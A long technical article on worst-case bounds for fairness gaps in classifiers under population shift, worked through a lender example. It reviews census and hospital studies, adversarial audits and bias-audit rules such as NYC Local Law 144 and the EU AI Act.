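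They also trained 18 classifiers on each dataset, one for each combination of three model types and six fairness criteria, and averaged the bounds. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion, followed by equal false positive or false negative rates, and then equalized odds, which takes the larger of those two gaps. Predictive parity, which compares how often the classifier's positive or negative predictions are right, was the most fragile. This ranking is an average, and according to the appendix, no single order holds on every dataset. The order also varies in the lender example, where wrong labels raise the gap in positive predictive value by more than the equalized odds gap, but missing people raise it by slightly less.

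These are worst cases, and actual label errors may do far less harm. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments with injected label bias. The equal opportunity gap grew with the bias on datasets where other features predicted group membership well. On COMPAS and a set of US census data, the gap didn't change significantly, even at the maximum level of bias. But the injected errors follow one pattern, and an auditor who doesn't know the real pattern can't assume it is mild.

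### Is a distance harder to interpret?

Fawkes and colleagues say that distributionally robust methods, which take the worst case over a set of populations, can represent many kinds of bias but are harder to interpret and can use less extra knowledge. The lender example supports this. The share of applicants missing is easier to explain than a Hellinger radius, and using it directly gives a much tighter bound. A Hellinger ball needs a radius of about 0.16 in each group to contain every population in which 5% of the group is missing. The worst gap over those balls is about 0.50, compared with 0.126 over only the populations with 5% of each group missing.

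However, "95% recorded applicants and 5% anyone at all" is an uncertainty set whose radius is the missing share, and limits on base rates are just as easy to explain. The objection therefore applies to general-purpose distances, not to all worst-case bounds. The advantage of the causal method is instead that it can combine several faults with whatever the auditor knows, without a new derivation each time.

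An auditor may also need to allow for both faulty data and a later shift. Suppose 5% of each group is missing and both base rates may then move by up to 0.05. The gap before the shift is at most 0.126. A group's acceptance rate can't move by more than its base rate does, so the shift adds at most 0.10 to the gap, and the lender can use 0.226 as a valid bound.

### When only approved borrowers have labels

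The lender's table lists true positive rates, which depend on how many refused applicants would have repaid, and the lender's own records can't contain that information. In group A, 3,200 of the 4,000 borrowers repaid, but anywhere from none to all of the 4,000 refused applicants might have repaid too. The true positive rate is therefore between 3,200/7,200 = 0.44 and 1. For group B it is between 0.34 and 1, so the equal opportunity gap could be as high as 0.66.

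Using only the people with labels is misleading here. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero, since the classifier accepted all of them. The demographic parity gap again avoids the problem because it doesn't require labels.

The lender could predict the missing labels with a model, but prediction errors distort the gap. Suppose 200 refused members of B would have repaid and the model predicts repayment for only 100 of them. Group B's true positive rate then appears to be 600/700 = 0.86, higher than group A's 0.80, so the disparity appears to favour B when it actually favours A. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap is within a given limit if the gap computed from predicted labels and the distortion are each within half that limit. Equal opportunity requires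 a stricter condition. They estimate the distortion from borrowers whom earlier versions of the decision rule accepted.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, instead limit how much default rates may differ between people with and without loans who have the same recorded features. The difference could come from something a loan officer or the applicant knew but nobody recorded. Evidence for the limit can come from defaults on other credit products, for example. In data from a large Australian bank, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. Rambachan and colleagues calculated a breakdown level, the counterpart of a tipping point, which is the difference in default rates at which this disparity might not exist.

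In the lender's table, 20% of refused applicants in A and 17% in B would have repaid. If each of these figures could be off by five percentage points, the equal opportunity gap could be 0.143, so the lender needs good evidence about the people it refuses. The method of Rambachan and colleagues requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of a loan. This condition fails if the labels come from a classifier that always refuses certain kinds. The lender could fix this by lending to a random sample of people it would otherwise refuse. With about 400 such loans in each group, it could estimate the repayment shares to within four percentage points.

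Some questions can be answered without the missing labels. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) test whether any values of the missing labels could justify a classifier's balance between accuracy and demographic parity. If none could, they construct an alternative that, whatever the missing labels are, is more accurate for both groups and has a demographic parity gap that is no larger. A regulator asking whether a less discriminatory alternative exists could use this result.

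### When the group isn't recorded

Many lenders don't record race at all. US regulators estimate it from surname and address, as *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) describes, which gives each applicant a probability of belonging to each group. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that such information generally can't determine the disparity and can only bound it. Among people with the same recorded characteristics $z$, the share who are both accepted and in group B satisfies

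$$\max(0,\; a_z + b_z - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{accepted and in B} \mid z) \;\le\; \min(a_z,\, b_z)$$

where $a_z$ is the share accepted and $b_z$ the share in group B. If an area is 95% group B and the lender accepts 30% of its applicants, then between 25% and 30% of them are accepted members of B. The range is narrow because almost everyone belongs to the same group.

Suppose the lender knows only that group B makes up one sixth of urban applicants and two sevenths of rural ones, as in the earlier breakdown by residence. It accepts 52% of urban and 40% of rural applicants. The true gap is 0.08, but the lender could reach several other conclusions:

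| How the lender treats group membership | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|
| Assigns everyone to their most probable group | None, since everyone counts as A |
| Assumes equal acceptance rates for A and B at each type of residence | 0.018 |
| Makes no assumption | Between −0.645 and 0.605 |

The first method is common, but it gives a biased estimate of disparity even with unlimited data, as *ℓBISG* (2026) shows for surnames. The second gives a precise estimate that is less than a quarter of the true gap. Only the last is certain to be correct, but it doesn't narrow the range of possible disparities.

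*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes bounds of this type for a bank whose own data don't record the group, when public data such as a census record both the group and a feature that the bank also has. In 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no variables, the bounds always contained the true demographic parity gap, but their average width was 0.569. The paper suggests using the average of all the possible values as an estimate. The estimate's errors nearly cancelled out across the simulations, but their spread was about 0.15, which is more than the lender's limit. Wide bounds can still be conclusive. When the researchers split Adult into two partial datasets to imitate this situation, every possible ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates was below 0.8, the level below which US regulators may suspect discrimination.

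Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied how missing group labels affect which fairness method an audit recommends. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%. But Tomar used the complete labels to measure the gaps between groups, so the result doesn't mean that those gaps are easy to measure without them.

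A small sample with known groups helps more than a better formula. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) describes how to bound the disparity using estimated race and the true race of 1% of people (1,500 of 150,000). The lender could ask 1,000 randomly chosen applicants for their group and compute an ordinary confidence interval, with a margin of about 0.077. Applicants who don't answer count as missing, and the lender can bound their effect the same way it bounds the effect of the lost records.

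## How the bounds compare with populations that did change

Every bound so far has been proved to hold when its assumptions do. But real populations may not satisfy those assumptions, and a valid bound can still be too high to be useful. Most of the experiments described so far don't address either problem, because the researchers produced the changes themselves or had no change at all. Giguere and colleagues set the new shares of categories when they tested Shifty, Kang and colleagues generated their populations at random, and Ehyaei and colleagues drew their HELOC samples from a single dataset. In 2022, Chen and colleagues instead compared their bounds with real differences between US states and between years.

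### The census study

The records come from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and cover all fifty states from 2014 to 2018. The classifier uses ten features, such as age, occupation and education, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The two groups are women and men. Chen and colleagues report 1,599,229 records. *Retiring Adult*, which introduced this version of the data, lists the same number for 2018 alone, so the five years together probably contain several times as many.

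The classifiers were linear scoring models with separate acceptance thresholds for women and men. Chen and colleagues varied both thresholds over a wide range. They then applied a classifier trained in one state to another state's data from the same year, or a classifier from 2014 to the same state's data from 2018.

To decide which bound to apply, they ran a test that compares two datasets and gives each variable a score for how much it has shifted:

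| Comparison | Score of the label | Scores of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | 0.000129 | 0.027 for class of worker, 0.036 for hours worked, 0.255 for race |
| Between 2014 and 2018 | 0.1 | All below 0.01 |

Chen and colleagues used the covariate shift bounds to compare states, because features shifted far more than labels between them. They used the label shift bound to compare years, because labels shifted more than features over time. The choice is less clear-cut for the years, because the paper describes both differences as about two orders of magnitude, but the scores for the years establish only a factor of at least ten.

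| Change | Gap | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another state | Equal opportunity | Covariate shift | Above the observed change, and tighter for accurate classifiers |
| To another state | Demographic parity | Covariate shift | Useful only for some pairs of thresholds |
| From 2014 to 2018 | Demographic parity | Label shift | Above the observed change, but of the same order of magnitude |

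These results appear only as surface plots, without a count of how often a bound held or an average of how far it was from the outcome. A bound of "the same order of magnitude" as the outcome can still be several times too high. Suppose the lender's gap rises by 0.02, from 0.08 to 0.10. A bound of 0.10 on the rise is five times too high and gives a worst case of 0.18, which fails even though the actual gap passes.

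The label shift bound was probably too high because the base rates of women and men moved in the same direction. Wages rose between 2014 and 2018 while the $50,000 threshold did not change, which would raise both base rates. The formula does not account for the direction of the shifts, so it overestimates the effect when both rates move together.

The mixed result for demographic parity between states is harder to interpret. The covariate shift bound for this gap needs no assumption about labels, so it can't be too low if $V$, the variance of the weights, is right. At the thresholds where the bound was unhelpful, either it was too high or the estimate of $V$ was too low, and the paper doesn't specify which. Estimating $V$ from ten features is difficult because many combinations of features occur in only one of the two states. The formula suggests that the bound works best at thresholds where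 acceptance rates are far from 0.50. With $V = 0.25$, it allows a group's acceptance rate to move by 0.25 if the rate is 0.50, but only by 0.11 if the rate is 0.05.

As in their comparison with replicator dynamics, Chen and colleagues appear to have set the radius to the size of the shift that occurred, so the study tests the formulas but not the choice of radius.

### When an assumption holds only roughly

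Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the census data satisfied their assumptions only approximately, and they describe the bounds as "approximately bounding" the change in disparity. That is reasonable for a research finding, but a certificate that holds only approximately does not guarantee that the disparity will stay within the bound.

For label shift, the lender can put a price on the approximation. Let $\eta_g$ be the largest amount by which either the true positive rate or the false positive rate of group $g$ might change. Under exact label shift it is zero. A group's acceptance rate is a weighted average of these two rates, so it can differ from the label shift prediction by at most $\eta_g$. The bound becomes

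$$|F(Q)| \le |F(P)| + B_A|s_A| + B_B|s_B| + \eta_A + \eta_B$$

where $B_g$ is the limit on the change in the group's base rate and $s_g$ its spread. If each rate can change by one percentage point, the lender's bound rises from 0.1375 to 0.1575.

A bound that ignores this term can be too low. Suppose the base rates move to 0.55 and 0.35, and the true positive rate in group B also falls from 0.75 to 0.65. Group B's acceptance rate then drops to 0.3575 and the gap is 0.1725, well above the certified 0.1375, even though the base rates stayed within their limits.

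Something similar probably happened in the census data. The people who crossed the $50,000 line as wages rose had been just below it, so they resembled lower earners more than established high earners did. A classifier from 2014 would tend to miss them, which lowers the true positive rate. The bound still exceeded the observed change, perhaps only because the two base rates moved together, which left slack in the bound.

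### Between states and over time

In 2021, *Retiring Adult* used the same survey to compare White and Black people. A classifier trained on nationwide data predicted a high income for White people 17.7 percentage points more often. Adjusting the thresholds for each group cut this gap to 0.3 points. But when the researchers adjusted a classifier this way in a single state and then tried it in the other 49, the gap often came back. An audit in the original state would not have revealed this problem, because the classifier had almost perfect demographic parity there.

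The same audit would have worked well over time. The demographic parity gap hardly changed from 2014 to 2018, whether or not the classifier was adjusted for fairness. Equal opportunity gaps were also stable, as were the demographic parity gaps in four other tasks, such as predicting employment or the length of a commute. Here the measured gap was a better guide to later years than any worst-case bound, which would have been higher.

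This stability may not be typical. The four years included no recession or pandemic, and a nationwide average can hide changes in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each state and compared women with men. They show cases where the gap grew and accuracy fell between 2014 and 2018.

More recently, Taturyan and colleagues also trained classifiers on data from one state, California, and tested them on 11 others. They tracked the overall share of positive predictions rather than a gap between groups. Their method should have kept this share nearly constant if the states differed only in group sizes. It came closer than the alternatives but didn't fully succeed, which they attribute to the states not differing exactly as their theory assumes. A certificate that lets only group sizes vary would therefore not have covered these states.

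*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) reports a test in eight states of classifiers trained on California data to predict public health insurance coverage. The paper's new method had the best fairness ratio in every state, so a fairness audit alone would have missed that it predicted poorly in Florida, Georgia and Texas, whose populations were very different from those of the other states.

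### In hospitals

Two medical models that Schrouff and colleagues studied in 2022 show larger failures. The first identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The second predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on patients in general units at a Boston hospital and tested it on those in the hospital's cardiac units, using records from 2001 to 2012.

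| Model | Gap | Original population | New population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | Accuracy, between age groups | 1.05 points | 12.86 points |
| Intensive care | Accuracy, between sexes | 1 point | 2.7 points |
| Intensive care | Demographic parity, between sexes | 0.002 | 0.016 |

The intensive care model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than other patients in the general units and better than other patients in the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both populations, so an audit that reports only the size of the largest gap would miss this reversal.

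Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the intensive care model to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. In the general units, which supplied the original data, the equalized odds gap fell to 0.00001, so the adjusted model would have passed any test of equalized odds there. In the cardiac units, where the model was used, the adjustment roughly tripled the gap, from 0.05 to 0.16.

Certificates would have had trouble with these changes too. The Colombian patients differed in age, in how common some conditions were given age and sex, and in the images themselves. This fits neither label shift nor covariate shift, so a certificate for either would not have covered it. (The accuracy gaps in the table would also need bounds of their own, since the formulas for demographic parity don't apply to them.)

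A valid bound on the demographic parity gap between sexes would probably have been far too high. If the intensive care model predicted a long stay for about half of the patients, the covariate shift bound allows the gap to rise by $\sqrt{V}$, which matches the observed rise of 0.014 only if $V$ is 0.0002. At that variance, a typical kind of patient becomes only 1.4% more or less common, and general and cardiac units surely differ by more than that.

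Davis and colleagues kept the longest record, checking their surgery models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The full data covered 1,739,666 operations. At the start, accuracy was 9 to 12.5 points higher for women than for men, depending on the model, and these gaps grew. In the pneumonia model, accuracy was at first 1.3 points higher for Black patients than for White patients. It then fell faster for Black patients and the gap ended up larger, so accuracy must have become higher for White patients. The accuracy gap by race in the readmission model stayed stable throughout.

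The initial test in that study was also imprecise for mortality, the rarest outcome. The 95% interval for the difference in true positive rates between women and men ran from −0.225 to 0.215. The test set probably contained fewer than 30 women who had died, so the test could have missed a large gap even if the population never changed.

None of these studies compares a certificate with the simplest alternative, which is to take today's gap and add the largest change seen in the past. If the lender's gap had never moved by more than 0.03 from one year to the next, this rule would predict at most 0.11 for next year. The rule guarantees nothing if the population changes in a new way. But if actual gaps exceeded its bounds as rarely as they exceeded a certificate's, and its bounds were lower, a lender would have little practical reason to prefer the certificate. The census data would allow this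 comparison, since fifty states give 2,450 ordered pairs for each year, though the pairs are not independent.

### Searching for bad populations

An auditor can also search for populations with a large gap instead of proving that none exist. *Adversarial Auditing of Machine Learning Models under Compound Shift* (Bhanot, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that does this, the Adversarial Auditor. It sorts held-out records into four categories by group and label, picks a new share for each category, and draws a sample with those shares. It then measures the classifier's equalized odds gap and its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative cases. The program repeats this 81 times, picking the next set of shares by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next.

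Bhanot and colleagues compared the optimizer with an evenly spaced grid of 81 populations and with 81 random ones. On hospital records, with a classifier that predicts death within 30 days of admission to intensive care, two of the optimizer's three versions found clearly worse results than the grid or the random draws, and the third found results about as bad as theirs. On Adult, they searched for the best results instead of the worst, and one version did slightly worse than the random draws.

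The highlighted worst case has an equalized odds gap of 0.389 and a balanced accuracy of 0.54, little better than guessing. The four shares printed for this case add up to 1.47 instead of 1, so the program presumably rescaled them.

This search has a more serious problem when used for equalized odds. Changing only the shares of group and label is label shift, which can't change the true equalized odds gap. If one of the 81 populations seems to have a larger gap than the others, the difference is due to sampling chance. After rescaling, a category could shrink to 1.7% of a sample of 1,500, or about 26 people, and a rate measured on 26 people can easily be off by 19 percentage points. An optimizer that searches for large gaps will tend to select samples in which chance has made the gap look larger.

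The idea is sound if the auditor searches over population changes that can affect the gap. The lender could vary the base rates if it measures demographic parity, or vary the shares of urban and rural applicants. It should also reweight all of its records instead of drawing small samples, and check the worst population on records it didn't use in the search.

A search then complements a certificate. If $Q^*$ is the worst population found and it belongs to the uncertainty set $U$, then

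$$|F(Q^*)| \;\le\; \sup_{Q \in U} |F(Q)| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The search gives a lower limit on the worst case and the certificate an upper limit. The difference between them is the most by which the bound can be too high. The lender's earlier numbers, leaving sampling error aside, give these differences:

| Uncertainty set | What the search tries | Largest gap found | Bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
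| Base rates move by up to 0.05 | A grid that includes the extremes | 0.1375 | 0.1375 | 0 |
| Reweighting, $V$ of 0.24 in A and 0.22 in B | Different urban shares | 0.109 | 0.558 | 0.449 |
| Reweighting, same limits | Weights that depend on the decision | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0 |
| Nobody's features move by more than 0.1 | Everyone within reach of the boundary | 0.18 | 0.52 (simplified condition) | 0.34 |

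The second and third rows have the same uncertainty set and the same bound. Comparing them proves that the large difference in the second row comes from a search that tried too few kinds of change. In the last row the bound is too high, because 0.18 is the exact worst case. An auditor can't tell from a large difference alone whether to improve the bound or the search.

Random draws can come close to the worst case when only a few numbers vary. For the first row, the largest gap among 81 random pairs of base rates would typically be about 0.130. With a dozen categories, 81 draws would cover far less of the set, and the largest gap among them could be well below the worst case.

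### What each method catches and misses

| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the original data | A gap that already exists | Any later change |
| Test on new data | A change in the gap, whatever its cause | Harm done before enough records arrive |
| Search | Particular populations with a large gap | Worse populations that it didn't try |
| Certificate | Every population in its set | Populations outside the set, and whether the worst case is likely |

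A test on new data makes the fewest assumptions, but it can be slow. Suppose the lender's gap rises to 0.1375, above the limit of 0.12. With the usual mix of groups, an auditor would need about 19,000 new records for an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the gap is above the limit. That is almost two years of applicants if the lender gets 10,000 a year. The delay is much shorter if the lender has to keep showing that its gap is below the limit, because it could not show this with a year's records that had a gap of 0.1375.

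*KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM, a standard method for detecting changes, to gaps between groups of patients. CUSUM adds up deviations from the normal gap as new data arrive and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches a real change sooner but causes more false alarms, so the paper reports both the delay and the average time between false alarms. The paper describes this work as an initial probe that falls well short of a validated monitoring tool. Tracking overall accuracy is not enough, because gaps can grow while accuracy looks stable.

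The lender can use either a search or a certificate to spot a possible problem before anyone is affected. The search is more useful for deciding what to do, because it produces a specific population that a credit officer can judge plausible or absurd. But only the certificate justifies a guarantee, since a search that finds nothing bad may have missed something. The drawback is that a lender who requires a certificate will reject some classifiers that would have been fine.

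If the lender had searched and certified only over urban shares, neither the search nor the certificate would have helped when the rural employer closed. A test on the next 10,000 applicants would have shown that the gap was by then 0.173, which is above the limit.

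## Using and checking a certificate in an audit

A certificate lets an auditor draw conclusions about years and branches that have no records yet. For example, the auditor can conclude that the lender's gap will stay below 0.118 as long as neither group's base rate moves by more than five percentage points and the two changes differ by at most two points. The certificate also includes the limits beyond which this conclusion stops applying, while a measured gap of 0.08 comes with no such limits. Chen and colleagues compare a fairness guarantee without a robustness bound to a measurement published without its uncertainty.

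The lender can also use the limits of the set to decide when to order a new audit. This works best if the lender can observe the quantity that defines the set. Every application form shows whether the applicant is urban, and 1,000 new applications are enough to estimate the urban share to within three percentage points. Base rates are much harder to estimate. Even if label shift holds exactly, a year's 2,000 decisions on group B determine its base rate only to within about four points, which is almost as large as the set's five-point limit. If two sets are equally realistic, an auditor should prefer the one whose defining quantity is easier to estimate.

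### The lender's results side by side

The next table shows the demographic parity results for the lender. The upper ends in the fourth column allow for sampling error at 95% confidence, and the last column compares them with the limit of 0.12.

| What the certificate allows to differ | Records needed | Worst-case gap | Upper end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original population) | Group, decision | 0.080 | 0.104 | Pass |
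| Base rates, by up to 0.05 in each group | Group, label, decision | 0.1375 | 0.162 | Fail |
| The same, but the two changes differ by at most 0.02 | Group, label, decision | 0.0935 | 0.118 | Pass |
| Urban share of all applicants, from 50% to 80% | Group, residence, decision | 0.109 | 0.131 | Fail |
| Mix of people in each group, with a variance of weights up to 0.01 | Group, decision | 0.179 | 0.203 | Fail |
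| Anything within a Hellinger distance of 0.035 in each group | Group, decision | 0.178 | 0.202 | Fail |
| Each person's features, by up to 0.1 | Group, decision, distance to the boundary | 0.180 | 0.204 | Fail |
| 5% of each group missing from the records | Group, decision | 0.126 | 0.149 | Fail |
| The same, if the chance of being missing depends only on group and label | Group, label, decision | 0.106 | 0.130 | Fail |
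| Category sizes, with equal base rates (bound derived from error rates) | Group, label, decision | 0.25 | 0.31 | Fail |

(The upper end for the urban share is the one-sided bound from Shifty's test. A two-sided interval would put it slightly higher.)

These numbers describe the same classifier over different sets of populations, so they don't contradict each other. The gap can reach 0.1375 if the base rates move apart, but can't exceed 0.0935 if they move nearly together. If the future population belongs to several of the sets, all their bounds apply, and the lender can rely on the lowest. If the lender knows only that the population will be in at least one of the sets, but not which, it has to use the highest.

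The table doesn't rank the methods either. A change of 0.05 in a base rate and a variance of 0.01 are in different units, and other limits would change the order of the rows. Every worst case except the last is the gap in some population that the assumptions allow, so only the last row fails because of a loose calculation. The true gap there can't exceed 0.05.

A lender that ran all ten calculations but published only one could pick from the two that pass, or from four if it left out sampling error. The auditor therefore has to fix the set before anyone sees the bounds.

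### What the auditor needs to see

Nine of the ten rows need only an audit trail, though one of the nine also needs data on residence. Cherian and Candès designed their intervals for this situation, and the bounds for label shift, reweighting and missing records start from the same columns.

The missing labels of refused applicants are a bigger obstacle than the model. If the lender can't estimate its true and false positive rates well, it can replace both spreads in the label shift bound with 1, the largest possible value. With a limit of 0.05 in each group, the worst case is 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.18. This is higher than 0.1375, but computing it requires no labels.

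Only the row about moving features requires access to the model. A lender that wants to keep its model secret could compute the distances to the boundary itself and hand them over, but then the auditor has to trust the lender's numbers. Letting the auditor recompute a random sample of them would be sensible.

### Classifiers built on language models

Suppose the lender replaces its model with a language model that reads the whole application, including a free-text letter, and answers yes or no. The audit-trail methods still work because they only count decisions. Randomness in the model's answers is not a problem either. Chen and colleagues explicitly allow classifiers that randomise, and the confidence interval from an audit with one decision per person already accounts for this randomness.

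Moving features is harder with letters, because there is no natural distance between them. The auditor could measure distance between the long lists of numbers that the model turns letters into, but the nearest boundary point may not correspond to any letter that a person could write. Long lists also take more computation: in the method of Ehyaei and colleagues, the arithmetic in each step grows with the cube of the number of features, so 1,000 numbers take about a million times as much as ten. Their method also assumes a deterministic classifier. If the model gives a probability for "yes", the auditor can measure distance by that score instead, as for boosted trees.

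Some assumptions are harder to defend when the data is text. If applicants start using AI tools to write their letters, people who would repay no longer write as they did in the audit data, and the label shift assumption fails even if the base rates stay the same. The variance of the weights is also nearly impossible to estimate, because almost every letter is unique and last year's letters won't recur.

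The certificate also assumes that the classifier is fixed. An outside provider may update its model without the lender's involvement, and changing the prompt also changes the classifier. The lender should record the exact model version and prompt, and treat a change in either as a reason for a new audit. Public benchmark records are poor audit data for such a model, because it may have been trained on them.

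### Acting on the two results

An audit with a certificate gives two results, one for the original population and one for the uncertainty set. Here "pass" means that the upper end of the interval is below the limit.

| Original population | Certificate | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Use the classifier, and audit again when the population leaves the set |
| Pass | Fail | Find the population behind the worst case and decide whether it could occur |
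| Fail | Fail | Deal with today's gap before worrying about next year's |
| Fail | Pass | Look for a mismatch between the two calculations |

The lender is usually in the second row. Its failed certificate does not prove unfairness, because the worst-case population may never occur and the bound may be too high. If past data justify the narrower limit on base rates, the lender passes. Otherwise it should monitor both groups closely or use a classifier that is less sensitive to base rates. For the urban share, it could collect more records or certify a narrower interval.

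The lender should not keep shrinking the set until the classifier passes. It needs a reason for the smaller set that it could have given before seeing the result.

The case in the last row should be impossible if the set contains the original population and both calculations measure the same gap at the same confidence level, because the worst case over a set can't be lower than the gap of one of its members. If it happens, the set probably leaves out the original population. For example, a perfect classifier for groups with base rates of 0.50 and 0.30 has a demographic parity gap of 0.20 today, but its gap is zero over populations with equal base rates. A certificate for that set would be correct but wouldn't show the gap that applicants face now.

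### When a gap calls for action

A failed test may reflect a large gap or just a small sample, so the right way to deal with today's gap can vary. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) gives a rule for choosing whether to mitigate, collect more data, monitor, or take no action. The rule uses the measured gap, the estimated probability that the true gap exceeds a threshold that matters, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of people with a positive label in the smaller group. The downsides of acting and of waiting determine how much evidence is enough.

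With the lender's 10,000 records, the probability that today's gap exceeds 0.12 is less than 0.1%. With 500 records and the same measured gap of 0.08, the probability would be about 23%, and only 40 members of group B would have a positive label. The lender doesn't need to act immediately with 10,000 records, but would need more data if it had only 500.

In simulations, Fan and Wang compared their rule with simpler ones:

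| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap only | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Confidence interval only | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Practical threshold only | 29.4% | 30.1% | 1.395 |
| Always mitigate | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Combined evidence | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

The combined rule does best, but the table's two error rates can't mean quite what their names suggest, because a rule that always mitigates should miss nothing and raise a false alarm in every case without real bias. Compared with using the gap alone, the combined rule lowers both error rates by more than two thirds but the cost by only 19%. Much of the cost must come from something the two rates don't measure, perhaps the delay while an organisation collects data.

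Fan and Wang also applied the rule to 38 audits of benchmark data. Based on the gap alone, the recommendation was mitigation in 32 of them. Under the combined rule, only 8 of those 32 kept that recommendation, while 20 changed to collecting data and 4 to monitoring. Nobody knows which recommendations were right, because benchmark data don't include a correct answer about whether to intervene.

The rule is weak as a regulatory tool because it recommends mitigation only once enough evidence exists, and the audited company often controls how fast that happens. A lender could stay at "collect more data" for years. In the simulations, the calibrated rule also waited too long when real bias was rare, which made its loss 54.5% higher than the best achievable. Fan and Wang accept that rare but serious harms may need precautionary policies instead. A deadline for collecting the data would also help.

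They name distribution shift as a kind of evidence that their rule doesn't yet use. A certificate could provide that evidence without changing the rest of the rule. An auditor would still use today's data to decide whether to mitigate or collect more data, and would use the tipping point to decide how closely to monitor a classifier that passes. The lender is almost certainly within the limit now but could cross it after a shift of 3.5 points in base rates, so its recommendation would change from "no action" to "monitor".

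### Judging someone else's certificate

Most people who meet a certificate will not have computed it. These questions catch the faults that came up with the lender and in the published methods:

- Who chose the uncertainty set, and did they choose it before seeing the bound? If the company chose it afterwards, ask for the other sets it tried.
- Does the set hold base rates fixed, as the Wasserstein certificates of Ehyaei and colleagues do? If so, a certificate for equal opportunity doesn't cover a rise in defaults.
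- Can the gap change at all within the set? An equalized odds gap certified against label shift is just today's gap under another name.
- Does the number include sampling error? For the lender's urban shares, this alone decides between pass and fail.
- Does the certificate bound disparity or loss? Only a bound on disparity can be compared with the lender's limit.
- How small is the radius? A certificate "against reweighting" with a variance of 0.001 gives the lender a worst case of 0.111, which looks fine. But the set excludes every population in which group A's urban share has moved by more than 1.4 percentage points. The curve over several radii, with its tipping point, would show this at once.
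- Where do the labels of refused people come from? If the answer is a model's predictions, the certificate should include a bound on the error in those predictions.
- Is it the same classifier? A new threshold, model version or prompt needs a new certificate.

The first and sixth questions seem the most important because they ask about choices that checking the mathematics can't reveal. A certificate can be mathematically correct but cover only populations that nobody was concerned about.

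### What audit rules ask for

As of December 2026, none of the main rules on bias audits requires a worst-case bound over future populations, but a certificate could support some of what they do require.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, so it doesn't apply to the lender. Employers may not use such a tool without an independent bias audit, completed and published every 12 months, according to FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*. The audit reports impact ratios, each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, and the law sets no minimum ratio. Yearly audits give some protection against a changing population, but only after the change has happened.

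The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, as CIO Dive reported. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The faults included inadequate review of the bias audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city agency has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026, and added notice requirements, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes.

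The EU's AI Act classifies assessing loan applications and analysing CVs as high-risk uses (Euronews, 2025). Article 10 requires providers to use data that are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and take account of the geographical setting where it will operate, and to examine the data for possible biases. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The Act sets no maximum disparity and doesn't specify which populations to consider. A provider could offer a certificate as evidence of robustness but would have to defend the set of populations it chose.

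These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the date for standalone high-risk systems such as credit scoring to December 2, 2027, and the date for systems built into products to August 2, 2028. The delay was partly meant to allow time for technical standards to be ready first, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. Those standards could still define what counts as evidence of robustness. The same law widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That may matter more to auditors than the new dates, since every method in the table requires data on group membership.

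The best-known numerical test is the US four-fifths guideline, which treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its rules on July 31, 2026, after a Justice Department opinion against them, as NT Lakis reports. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the Guidelines and has sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Anyone citing the guideline should check whether the rescission is final.

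The guideline was written for employment, and US credit law has moved in the same direction. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that since July 21, 2026, the main federal regulation on credit discrimination has no longer included the "effects test", which let regulators act on unequal outcomes without showing intent. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept this reading of the law. A lender may still want to know its ratio, for its own policy or in case the rules change again.

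| Population | Accepted, group A | Accepted, group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
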